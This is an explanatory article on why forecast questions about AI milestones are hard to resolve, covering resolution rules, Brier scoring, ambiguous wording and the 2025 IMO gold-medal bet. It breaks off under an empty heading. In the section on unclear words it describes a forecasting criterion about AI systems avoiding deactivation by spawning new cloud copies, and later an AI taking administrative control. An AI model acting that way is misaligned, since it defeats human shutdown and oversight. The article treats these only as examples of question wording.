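# Why forecasts about AI milestones are hard to resolve: question wording, benchmark scores and developers' claims

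## How a forecast question is written, resolved and scored

A forecast question is a question about the future that people answer with probabilities. Someone later resolves it by checking the answer against what happened. Many of these questions are about artificial intelligence (AI) milestones. A milestone is a stated level of ability or achievement, such as a given test score or a gold medal in a mathematics competition. Forecasters estimate how likely AI is to reach it by some date, or when it will. People make these forecasts in surveys, in bets with each other, on websites such as Metaculus and Manifold, and on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where they trade on the answer with money.

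Resolving a question about the unemployment rate mostly means copying down a figure that a government office publishes. AI milestones are harder to resolve because people who have read the same announcement disagree about whether the milestone was reached. How that disagreement is settled determines the forecasters' scores and sometimes who receives a good deal of money, and it affects any later claim about how predictable AI progress was.

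### The parts of a question

A fairly simple AI question is Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). It concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects. The event is the highest score that any AI model has reached on the exam, and the deadline is 18 December. Under the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the answer, the resolution source is an online dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Good Judgment Open's staff are the resolver, meaning they apply the criteria. They only have to look up a number in one column of the dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on the deadline day. Forecasters spread their probability over seven ranges, from "less than 40%" to "75% or more". The top score was 38.3% when the question opened in February. Forecasting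 stops about fourteen hours before the staff check the score, so nobody can forecast after seeing the final figure.

Suppose a developer announces a score of 80% on 17 December and the Center has not posted it by the following afternoon. On a plain reading of the question, the 80% does not count. On Metaculus, it might count under the same wording. Metaculus' *Question checklist* distinguishes questions about what a source will do from questions about the truth, where the source is only a convenient way to check, and the site assumes by default that the question writer wants the "true answer". The checklist's example of a truth question is whether 2021 would be the hottest year on record "according to NASA", so even the words "according to" do not show which kind a question is.

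The possible outcomes depend on the form of the question. A yes/no question needs a threshold and a date. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, which resolved no, set both for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Other questions resolve to a number or a date, or to "above the range" if the result exceeds the range offered. Metaculus labels a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them or rested on an assumption that proved false. Forecasters get no score in either case. Parts of a single question can also resolve differently. For Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which had a deadline of September 2026, the administrators entered 91 for a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for a computer-use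 test and 81.9 for a composite index, and annulled the part about FrontierMath's hardest tier.

### Who resolves, and who has the last word

Anyone with an account can propose a question on Metaculus. Moderators choose and edit the good ones, and only administrators can resolve them. Administrators go by the question's text, which Metaculus likens to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the text differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Administrators can also clarify an open question, replace a defunct source, and re-resolve a question if they find a mistake. For the few questions that could rank in the top 1% for impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group that decides the resolution. In its competitions, Metaculus makes the final resolution at its "sole discretion".

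Manifold, where people bet play money, lets whoever created a question decide how it resolves. It treats this as a matter of principle, since creators feel that they own their markets, but its guidance lets others step in when a creator has gone inactive and the answer is obvious. Unlike most platforms, Manifold also lets creators resolve a market partly to yes. Its *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* recommends resolving to 75% yes, instead of cancelling the market, when the creator thinks that something sort of happened.

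Traders on Polymarket hold tokens that pay $1 if their answer wins and nothing if it loses. In ordinary markets, anyone can propose the answer by putting up a bond, typically $750, and Polymarket has no resolver on staff. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objector must post an equal bond, which starts a second round of proposals. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the decision goes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who debate for a day or two and then vote for about two more. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA* lists their choices as no, yes, unknown (a 50-50 split) and "too early". Polymarket may publish extra context for the voters but may not change the question's basic intent.

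Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides the outcomes of its own contracts. Each contract specifies a "source agency" and a "payout criterion". In one AI contract, the source agency is the benchmark site LiveBench, and the contract pays if a chosen company has the highest-ranked model there. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that staff normally read the source and settle within hours. When the outcome is unclear, the January 2025 rulebook allows Kalshi to pay out at the last traded price, so a "yes" contract last traded at ten cents pays ten cents. If that price looks unfair, an Outcome Review Committee decides, and its decision is "final and not subject to review". Kalshi can also replace the source agency after trading has begun, which could change the outcome when the source is a leaderboard.

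Survey organisers usually resolve the questions themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some professional or academic background in AI, forecast the year's developments. Most questions were resolved using published figures, but one of those figures later changed. The best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, went from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis appeared. Another question concerned OpenAI's own rating of how dangerous its models' powers of persuasion were. The organisers marked it "N/A" because OpenAI had dropped that category from its safety framework in April. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares experts' forecasts with those of AI systems, instead takes the status of its questions from Metaculus, including any annulments.

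Private bets have no administrator, so the two sides have to agree on the outcome or find a third person to decide it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. By the deadline, the bettors could not tell what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" covered. They picked an arbiter, who made a ruling but was still not certain it was right. People who publish predictions under their own name often grade themselves. The annual State of AI Report had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. It counted this as a "hit" when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on one web-development ranking, but added that this was not overall supremacy.

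### What a wrong resolution costs

The usual measure of a yes/no forecast is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters have no incentive to misreport what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts with a more obvious rule, which gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the right answer. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to score 0.68 by reporting 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) but 0.80 by reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person can expect 0.16 by reporting 80% and 0.20 by reporting 100%, and no other report has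 a lower expected score than the honest one. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

But the outcome in the formula is whatever the resolver enters. If an event happens and the resolver rules that it did not, the forecasters who saw it coming pay for it:

| Forecast of yes | Score if the resolver rules yes | Score if the resolver rules no | Cost of a wrong no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
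| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.98 |

If a question that should resolve "yes" is wrongly resolved "no", a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, rises by twice the forecast probability minus one. The error therefore most hurts those who were most confident in the correct answer. Someone who said 10% gets the 0.01 that someone who said 90% should have received. On an exchange, a trader who paid 90 cents for "yes" loses the 90 cents instead of making ten.

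Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of a wrong ruling, but a single one against a 90% forecast still adds 0.008 to the average score over a hundred questions. That is large compared with some differences between forecasting methods. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports an average of 0.107 for its most sophisticated way of combining forecasts and 0.108 for its ordinary community forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on forecasting bots, counts as worthwhile a statistical correction that improved the bots' scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. Two such wrong rulings in a hundred would cancel out about that much improvement. There also aren't hundreds of AI milestones to average over. It already takes many questions to tell a forecaster who rightly says 70% from one who should have said 60%, and a question about a major milestone may take years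 to resolve.

Forecasters who expect resolution mistakes will also adjust for them in advance. If someone thinks a milestone is 90% likely and that the resolver will get the answer backwards one time in ten, their best forecast of the resolution is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Anyone who reads the 82% as a forecast of the milestone itself will underestimate how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Gil points out that predicting an arbiter is also less interesting than predicting the world, which matters on sites where people forecast because they enjoy it.

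### Why question writers like benchmarks

For these reasons, writers of AI questions tend to choose events that leave the resolver little to decide, and so they often use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions with known solutions, which a program can grade, and the score is the share that the model gets right. The harness, which is the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts, can also affect the score and is easy to overlook. When OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI got different results on the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing time, or run a different subset of the problems.

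Many benchmarks also have a human baseline to help people who have never seen the tasks interpret a score. RE-Bench, for example, has seven machine-learning research problems. As Epoch AI explains, each comes with working but mediocre code. A system scores 0 on a problem if it leaves the code's performance unchanged and 1 if it matches a baseline set by human experts, and its final score is the average over the problems. Readers could take the best result of 2025, 1.13, to mean that a system outperformed the experts, but it came from five of the seven problems.

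Benchmarks appeal to question writers because they supply a number and a date. In the same survey, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score of 2025 was 40%, and the answer was 40.7%. Nobody had to debate what "good at mathematics" means. By contrast, Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) into conditions someone can check. If a question leaves the phrase vague, forecasters answer slightly different questions, but pinning it down takes a great deal of effort. A benchmark seems to offer that precision with less work.

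The writer of a question about a benchmark score still has decisions to make. On Manifold, the user Bayesian ran a market about the top-scoring model on FrontierMath and was unsure, well after opening it, whether to use Epoch AI's independent test or the highest score anyone had reported. Benchmarks also change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* allows for this by switching to the updated problems if they are of comparable difficulty. The revision may be why Metaculus annulled its own question on the same tier, though that is a guess.

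Even a question with a clear source and a diligent resolver can go wrong, because its wording may not match the event it is meant to capture. Gil recalls a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. A question can also depend on an announcement that may not be accurate. One Kalshi contract, on whether any of four AI developers has paused development, relies on releases from those same developers and on reporting by The New York Times. Nearly two thousand people have forecast on Metaculus when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The announcement will be easy to date, but it will be harder to establish whether the system can do what its developer says, and at first the developer may be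 the only one with the evidence.

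## How the wording of a question comes apart from the event it is about

The North Korean missile market had precise rules and a named source, yet it resolved "no" after North Korea launched a missile. Other questions go wrong because their rules are unclear, or because the answer depends on something the writer didn't mean to ask about. In *Best practices for question writing*, Parallel Forecast, a project that wrote dozens of AI questions, sorted these problems into six types, several of which can occur in a single question: ambiguity, underspecification, spurious resolution, trivial pathways, badly set thresholds and bad incentives.

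### Unclear words and missing cases

A question is ambiguous if one of its terms has several meanings. Parallel Forecast's examples are "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge", which roughly means knowledge that programmers write into a system instead of letting the system learn it. Whole phrases can also be ambiguous. Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, examined a forecasting study that asked when AI systems would be able to survive without human help. One condition was that they could avoid "being deactivated" outside a controlled environment. An easy reading requires only that an AI system rent computers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone shuts one down, while a much harder reading requires it to break into secured private computing clusters. Pfau thought that ambiguity in this part of the study could explain up to a tenfold difference between forecasters' probabilities,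 so some of their apparent disagreement about AI may have been about what the question meant.

A question is underspecified if its rules leave out a case that then occurs, even if every word in it is clear. Suppose a question resolves yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. An article then reports that the software does better than people on business meetings but worse on most other kinds of speech. The rules do not cover a mixed result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's test for this problem is to imagine putting the question to a clairvoyant. This question fails the test, because even someone who had already read every future article on speech recognition would have to ask what the writer meant.

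If a question's wording doesn't settle what happens when sources disagree, the same forecast can be right on one site and wrong on another. This happened to forecasts that Nicolás Maduro would win Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government announced that he had won, but the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had. Polymarket's question named "official information from Venezuela" as its primary source but also mentioned a consensus of credible reporting. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful* recounts that Polymarket resolved the question to González, with over $6 million bet. Four days before the resolution, traders had put Maduro at 75%. Metaculus accepted the electoral council's results "or other credible sources" and resolved its question to Maduro. Manifold's question defined the winner as whoever the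 council declared, which left no room for dispute.

### Clear rules that give the wrong answer

In a spurious resolution, the outcome fits the wording of a question but not what its writer meant to ask. One of Parallel Forecast's examples adapts a real question about whether an incident in the South China Sea, which several countries claim, would cost lives by 2018. If a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat, the answer would have been yes, though the question was presumably about conflict between states. An AI example is whether any government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the United States nationalised Ford to protect car manufacturing, the answer would be yes on a literal reading, because Ford has a research division working on self-driving cars.

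Reading the rules more carefully does not help here, because everyone can agree on what they require and still find the answer silly. The missile market went wrong in the opposite direction, and a comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a similar case. Kalshi ran a market headlined "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" The rules carefully defined broad relief, but they also required the government to grant it by law or executive order. The government announced relief by another route, and traders who had relied on the headline lost real money. The Supreme Court later struck the plan down, so the right answer to the headline question is also less clear than it seemed at the time. The commenter argues more broadly that each added detail is another place where the rules can differ from the headline.

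### Questions that turn on something else

A question can resolve correctly and still measure the wrong thing if its outcome depends mostly on a cause unrelated to what makes the question interesting. Parallel Forecast calls this a trivial pathway. Its example asks when an AI agent that uses no hardcoded knowledge will be superhuman at Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down structures by catapulting birds at them. The question is interesting because it seems to test how well AI can reason about physical objects. But few people seemed interested in the yearly competition for such agents, and performance had even declined over the years, so a forecaster would have done better to ask whether anyone with enough money and skill was going to try.

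*Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the competition's organisers, who reported that none of the best agents came close to good human players. No agent based on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had reached the semi-finals. Perhaps the game is hard for deep learning, or perhaps no strong team had entered. The question stays unresolved either way, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

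Parallel Forecast found the same problem in a question about how much practice the best learning agent for Dota 2, a team-based computer game, would need in 2020. Norelli and Panconesi (2021), in *OLIVAW*, put the training behind OpenAI's agent at more than 10,000 years of gameplay. If nobody built a new agent by 2020, that figure would stand, however much training methods had improved in the meantime. The forecaster would mainly have been predicting which projects OpenAI would choose. Another question was whether two years would pass, at some point before 2024, without a 32-fold increase in the computing power behind the largest AI experiment. Forecasters could answer it largely from how often anyone runs a very big experiment, without considering what drives the trend, such as the price of computing.

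### Thresholds and incentives

A question with clear wording and the right subject can still have a useless threshold. One example is the date by which AI could do 100% of jobs about as well as the median employee, at less than 10,000 times the cost. That date could be much later than the date for 99.999% of jobs, because some tiny occupation may be surprisingly hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of underwater basket weaving. A threshold can also be so loose that everybody knows the answer, as with whether the world would invest less than $100 trillion in AI research and development in 2020. Thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion would have made people think.

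Forecasters can sometimes get a better expected score by entering a probability they don't believe. Suppose a site asks whether the world will end in 2024, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster is scored whichever way the question resolves, and nobody will be scored if the world ends. The forecaster therefore does best by entering the lowest probability the site allows, such as 1%. Questions about whether AI will cause human extinction have the same problem.

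Traders with money at stake may also be able to change the outcome. Polymarket once ran a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. The rules subtracted the account's total tweets at the start of the week from the total at the end, so deleting old tweets lowered the count. According to the trader Avraham Eisenberg, someone tipped Soulja Boy a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more for deleting tweets. Soulja Boy deleted a lot of them. At least one trader made $30,000, and another lost $15,000. AI developers have much more control over AI milestones than a trader has over a rapper's tweets, since they decide what to test and when to announce the results.

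### How far the forecast can drift from the event

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has stated what a good forecasting target should look like. Let E be the occurrence, or near occurrence, of some important event, and let Y mean that the world has met the question's target. For the target to be an accurate indicator of the event, two conditions should hold:

P(Y given E) ≈ 1

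P(not Y given not E) ≈ 1

A question should almost always resolve yes if the event it is about happens and no if it does not. Dafoe names two ways for a target to fall short. People may be able to "game" it, reaching the target while the important event is still far off. Or the target may depend on something irrelevant, such as whether researchers happen to adopt it as a symbol and focus their work on it.

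The effect on a forecast follows from basic probability. The target is met either along with the event or without it, and these cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up:

P(Y) = P(Y and E) + P(Y and not E)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives:

P(Y) = P(E) × P(Y given E) + P(not E) × P(Y given not E)

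Here is an invented case. A question writer wants to know whether a robot will be able to clean an ordinary home by 2030. To have something checkable, the writer asks whether a robot will pass a particular cleaning contest by then. A forecaster thinks that the ability has a 60% chance of arriving in time. If it does, the forecaster gives a 70% chance that some robot passes the contest, since the company with the best robot might not enter. If the ability does not arrive, there is still a 10% chance that somebody tunes a robot to the contest's test flat and passes anyway. The forecast should then be:

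P(Y) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46

A reader who takes the 46% as the chance that robots will be able to clean homes underestimates that chance by 14 points, though the forecaster has made no mistake. Cases where robots have the ability but fail the contest lower the forecast by 18 points (0.6 × 0.3), and false passes raise it by 4 (0.4 × 0.1). With a target closer to Dafoe's ideal, where the chance of a pass is 0.95 if robots have the ability and 0.02 if they don't, instead of 0.7 and 0.1, the forecast would be about 58% and the reader would be off by only two points.

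The two errors push the forecast in opposite directions, so they can also cancel out. If the chance of a false pass were 45%, the forecast would be 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60, the same as the forecaster's probability for the ability itself, but the question would give the wrong answer 36% of the time. So a forecast that matches the probability of the event doesn't prove that the question tracks the event.

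Someone who knew both conditional probabilities could work back from the 46% to the 60%:

P(E) = (0.46 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.60

But forecasters on a platform usually give a single number, P(Y). Two forecasters who agree about robots can give different numbers because they disagree about the contest, and a reader cannot tell this from a disagreement about robots.

### Abilities that nobody turns into a system

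The formula is especially troublesome when the event is that something has become possible, because P(Y given E) then includes the chance that somebody bothers to do it. Parallel Forecast gives the example of the board game Othello. Suppose someone in 2000 forecast that, by 2020, a program would play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. Programs that relied on human knowledge of the game had already beaten the world champion, so the interesting part was learning from self-play. By 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, and Parallel Forecast thought it very plausible that the same design would work for Othello. But as far as the project knew, nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello player with it, so the forecast would have resolved as false even though the technology probably existed.

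Norelli and Panconesi, two computer scientists in Rome, trained an Othello program called OLIVAW for 30 days on a free Google cloud service, where it played about 50,000 games against itself. It beat the Italian champion 4–0 in December 2018. The next month it lost 2–1 to a former world champion, and Norelli and Panconesi described it as "not yet superhuman". For that match, they let OLIVAW examine only about 1,000 positions per move. With 10,000, it narrowly won a tournament of eight programs. Second place went to a version of Edax, a conventional program, that strong players consider at least as good as the best humans. The paper reports no match between the stronger OLIVAW and a human champion.

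On this evidence, the strict answer for 2020 is probably still no. That answer depends more on how much searching two academics allowed their program in one match than on whether self-play works for Othello.

A counterfactual question asks what would happen if someone tried, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess whether anyone will. Parallel Forecast's version is whether, if someone ran the experiment with 2020's technology and a stated budget, it would seem more than 95% likely that they could create a superhuman Othello player by self-play alone. But there is no event to look up, so someone, such as a panel of experts, has to judge what would have happened. OLIVAW would be good evidence but wouldn't quite settle the question. The answer might be yes with DeepMind's budget but unclear with OLIVAW's.

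### Questions that are easy to settle and questions that matter

The counterfactual version is closer to what people want to know, but harder to resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a general trade-off between rigour and relevance. Some questions have clear answers but doubtful importance, while others are important but may take decades to resolve or have no checkable answer.

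Supporters of clear resolution argue that a vague question leads traders to predict the resolver's judgement rather than the event. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* gives the example of a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. It argues that hedge funds trading on this market would have researched whether its creator sympathised with Russia or Ukraine, because the creator would decide any unclear case. In the discussion of the follow-up post, supporters of this view compare an ambiguous market to a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. If the security's price drops, an investor cannot tell whether Google is in trouble or the chief executive is going bald.

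A critic replied that the security would be fine because traders can allow for a 5% risk, and over thousands of markets, surprising resolutions help them about as often as they hurt. That seems right for someone who trades in thousands of markets, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether AI will reach one particular milestone and has only one market price to go by.

A clearly worded question can still have an answer that is not useful. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two made-up forecasts. In one, the chance that annual world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045 is 45% if AI passes a certain coding benchmark by 2030 and 10% if it does not. In the other, the chance is 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. The baseball question is easy to settle, but its answer has no bearing on growth.

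In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much more informative the AI questions on forecasting platforms could be. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), and wrote 75 questions about events that would change the interviewees' minds. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would shift their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The measure also accounts for how likely each answer is, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

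Eight people is a small sample, and the platforms had not written their questions to predict extinction, so the ninefold figure is rough. But the study suggests that important questions can have checkable answers with enough work. One of the most informative questions concerned AI systems taking administrative control away from people. Outcomes that would count include AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that writing such criteria was laborious. Long lists of conditions can also cause problems, as they did for Kalshi's traders.

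Several replies to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* defend Manifold's looser style by arguing that many people would not bother to create a market if they had to meet Metaculus' standard of precision. That is a good defence for bets among friends, but it is weaker for a question with thousands of forecasters, since one person's hour of drafting could spare all of them an argument.

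Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters a mixture of questions. For a distant outcome such as AI disrupting office work by 2040, they suggest a cluster of short-term indicators, each strongly related to the outcome but only weakly to the others. For questions with no checkable answer, they would score forecasters on how well they predict the judgments of other skilled forecasters. This scoring gives forecasters feedback within days, but the researchers concede that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

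### How common ambiguous questions are

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI questions are ambiguous. The closest figures come from a forum comment in August 2024, in which Pfau guessed that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift Pfau's own forecast by more than 10%. For Polymarket as a whole, Pfau guessed that fewer than 5% of markets were contentious. Pfau did not report a sample or a count, but was an active forecaster and complained specifically that most questions about AI benchmarks did not say whether a system could search the web, or whether it could attempt a problem many times and submit its most common answer. Of the three questions in which Pfau had invested most on Manifold, two depended heavily on details that the rules left out. Pfau expected that halving the rate of ambiguity would be easy but getting it down to 5%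 would be hard.

Better measurements exist for forecasting questions in general. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system in which AI agents draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents reject any that look ambiguous or hard to resolve. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 survived. An expert forecaster carefully resolved a random 100 of these and found that three needed annulling because data were missing. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected, and in the other two the sources the question allowed did not publish them.

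From those three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their machine-written questions need annulment, compared with about 8% of human-written questions historically on Metaculus. The uncertainty range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the machine-written questions may need annulment just as often. Expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions and accepted 75.2%. They rejected 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting and 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, even though every question had already passed an automatic check for ambiguity.

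These results don't confirm or refute Pfau's guess. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into twelve topics, none of which was AI, and a question can be ambiguous enough to change a forecast without having to be annulled. The number of annulled questions also depends on how readily the resolver annuls a question it can't answer. The system's main resolvers, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, would have given an answer to all 1,499 questions, including the three in the expert's sample that had no answer.

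## One result, several verdicts: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gold medals

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics contest for high-school students. Forecasters had been betting for years on whether an AI would win gold there. Some of their questions resolved yes and others no, and Manifold had annulled one before the contest. Hardly anyone disputed that the proofs were right. The verdicts differed because the questions had different criteria. In particular, some required an AI that the public could use.

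At the IMO, each country enters a team of up to six students. They sit two four-and-a-half-hour exams, each with three problems, using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The score needed for a gold medal varies from year to year.

### A bet between two AI researchers

The best-known of these forecasts came out of an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought it could advance much more abruptly. In November 2021 they found a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

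The bet was for credibility rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two, because he had given that outcome twice Christiano's probability (0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2). If no AI did, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome were nearly the same (0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1).

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI progress suddenly becomes very fast, from 30% to 50%. These are large changes to base on a school mathematics contest, and he admitted that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

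In a second prediction, he gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6. He was more confident about this one because a machine could win gold in a year when the problems suited it, and developers would have several years to try. One commenter, a former IMO medallist, gave the example of the 2015 contest, in which a specialised program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6.

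### What the bet left open

Yudkowsky's 16% was originally about the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that wins gold. He then noticed that its rules required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his prediction as over 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's summary of the bet, however, was about an AI "made before the IMO" that wins gold "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". An AI built in November 2025 could satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's, and the "etc." left unclear which other rules applied, including the open-source requirement.

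The bet also became a popular play-money market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In July 2024, the creator changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025". A trader called the new deadline "nuts" because solutions to the problems appear online almost immediately. Any model finished in the autumn would have been trained on them, the trader argued, and nobody could check a company's claim to have filtered them out. The trader also complained that the market favoured yes, since only one of the two men had to be satisfied.

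Other traders on Manifold argued about whether a new model could settle the question early by scoring gold on the 2024 problems. Christiano eventually replied that he would judge only on the 2025 contest. Someone else had assumed that proofs must be in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, because the Grand Challenge used it. According to another trader, Christiano had already said he would concede to either formal proofs or proofs in ordinary language.

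DeepMind's result at the 2024 contest showed that the details could matter. Its specialised systems scored 28 points, enough for silver, but people had first translated the problems into formal language. According to DeepMind's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. If they had scored a little higher, the bettors would have had to decide whether three days was too long.

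### The rules Christiano added

In July 2025, before any results were out, Christiano posted rules on Manifold for deciding whether he had lost. He would accept formal proofs in any system or proofs in ordinary language. An AI that wrote in ordinary language could draft many proofs but had to pick one itself. Otherwise a developer could submit fifty and let the grader find a correct one. People could translate a problem into formal language, but not in a way that would have given a human contestant any real help. If the problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer.

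A system couldn't count partial credit for incomplete solutions towards gold. Christiano expected companies to grade their own attempts and would accept any defensible result, without disputing whether a solution deserved six points or seven. If the grading was seriously uncertain, he would resolve the question to his own probability that the solutions deserved gold, assuming a capable team leader had argued the AI's case to the jury. He would lean towards no if a proof was longer than any student could have written.

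The time limit was the same as the students', four and a half hours for each day's problems. A company might report how long its system spent on the problems it solved and leave out the hours it spent on the others. Christiano would therefore assume that the system divided its time equally among the problems it hadn't yet solved. Suppose it solves problem 4 almost instantly but never solves problem 6. An even split would give problem 5 only 2.25 hours, so it would count if the company reported spending two hours on it, but not three. If a company wouldn't say how long its system ran, and the design seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume that it had gone over the limit.

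For a system to count as built before the contest, the software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen the settings. Without the last condition, a company could define a hundred systems and report whichever one got gold. Making a hundred full-length attempts and reporting the best did not count either. But a company could split its computers between a hundred approaches and use an automatic rule to choose among them. If a hundred companies each made an attempt, one success would be enough. Christiano would trust a company that made its attempt within a week of the contest. After a longer delay, he would start to suspect the company of adjusting the system after seeing the problems.

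None of the rules required a company to release its system, which settled the open-source question in Yudkowsky's favour. The question of the deadline was still unsettled, because Yudkowsky hadn't said whether he agreed with Christiano's reading. Christiano thought he would have given about 10%, not 8%, to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He wrote that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on a late attempt, but "we just weren't predicting the same event". The Manifold market would probably still have resolved yes.

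### Two scores of 35

These rules about late attempts turned out to be unnecessary. On Saturday 19 July, three days after the second exam, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score, for a total of 35 out of 42. OpenAI published the proofs, and no one has found an error in them, though they are terse and only partly grammatical.

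DeepMind announced the same score for the same five problems the following Monday. Its system was a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel before answering. It also worked in ordinary language within the time limit. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' papers, graded its solutions. DeepMind had given the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on approaching IMO problems.

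Only 26 of the 630 students scored above 35, according to Scientific American (2025). But 35 was the minimum score for gold, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. Who graded the proofs, and how strictly, therefore mattered more than usual.

### Arguments about the announcement and the grading

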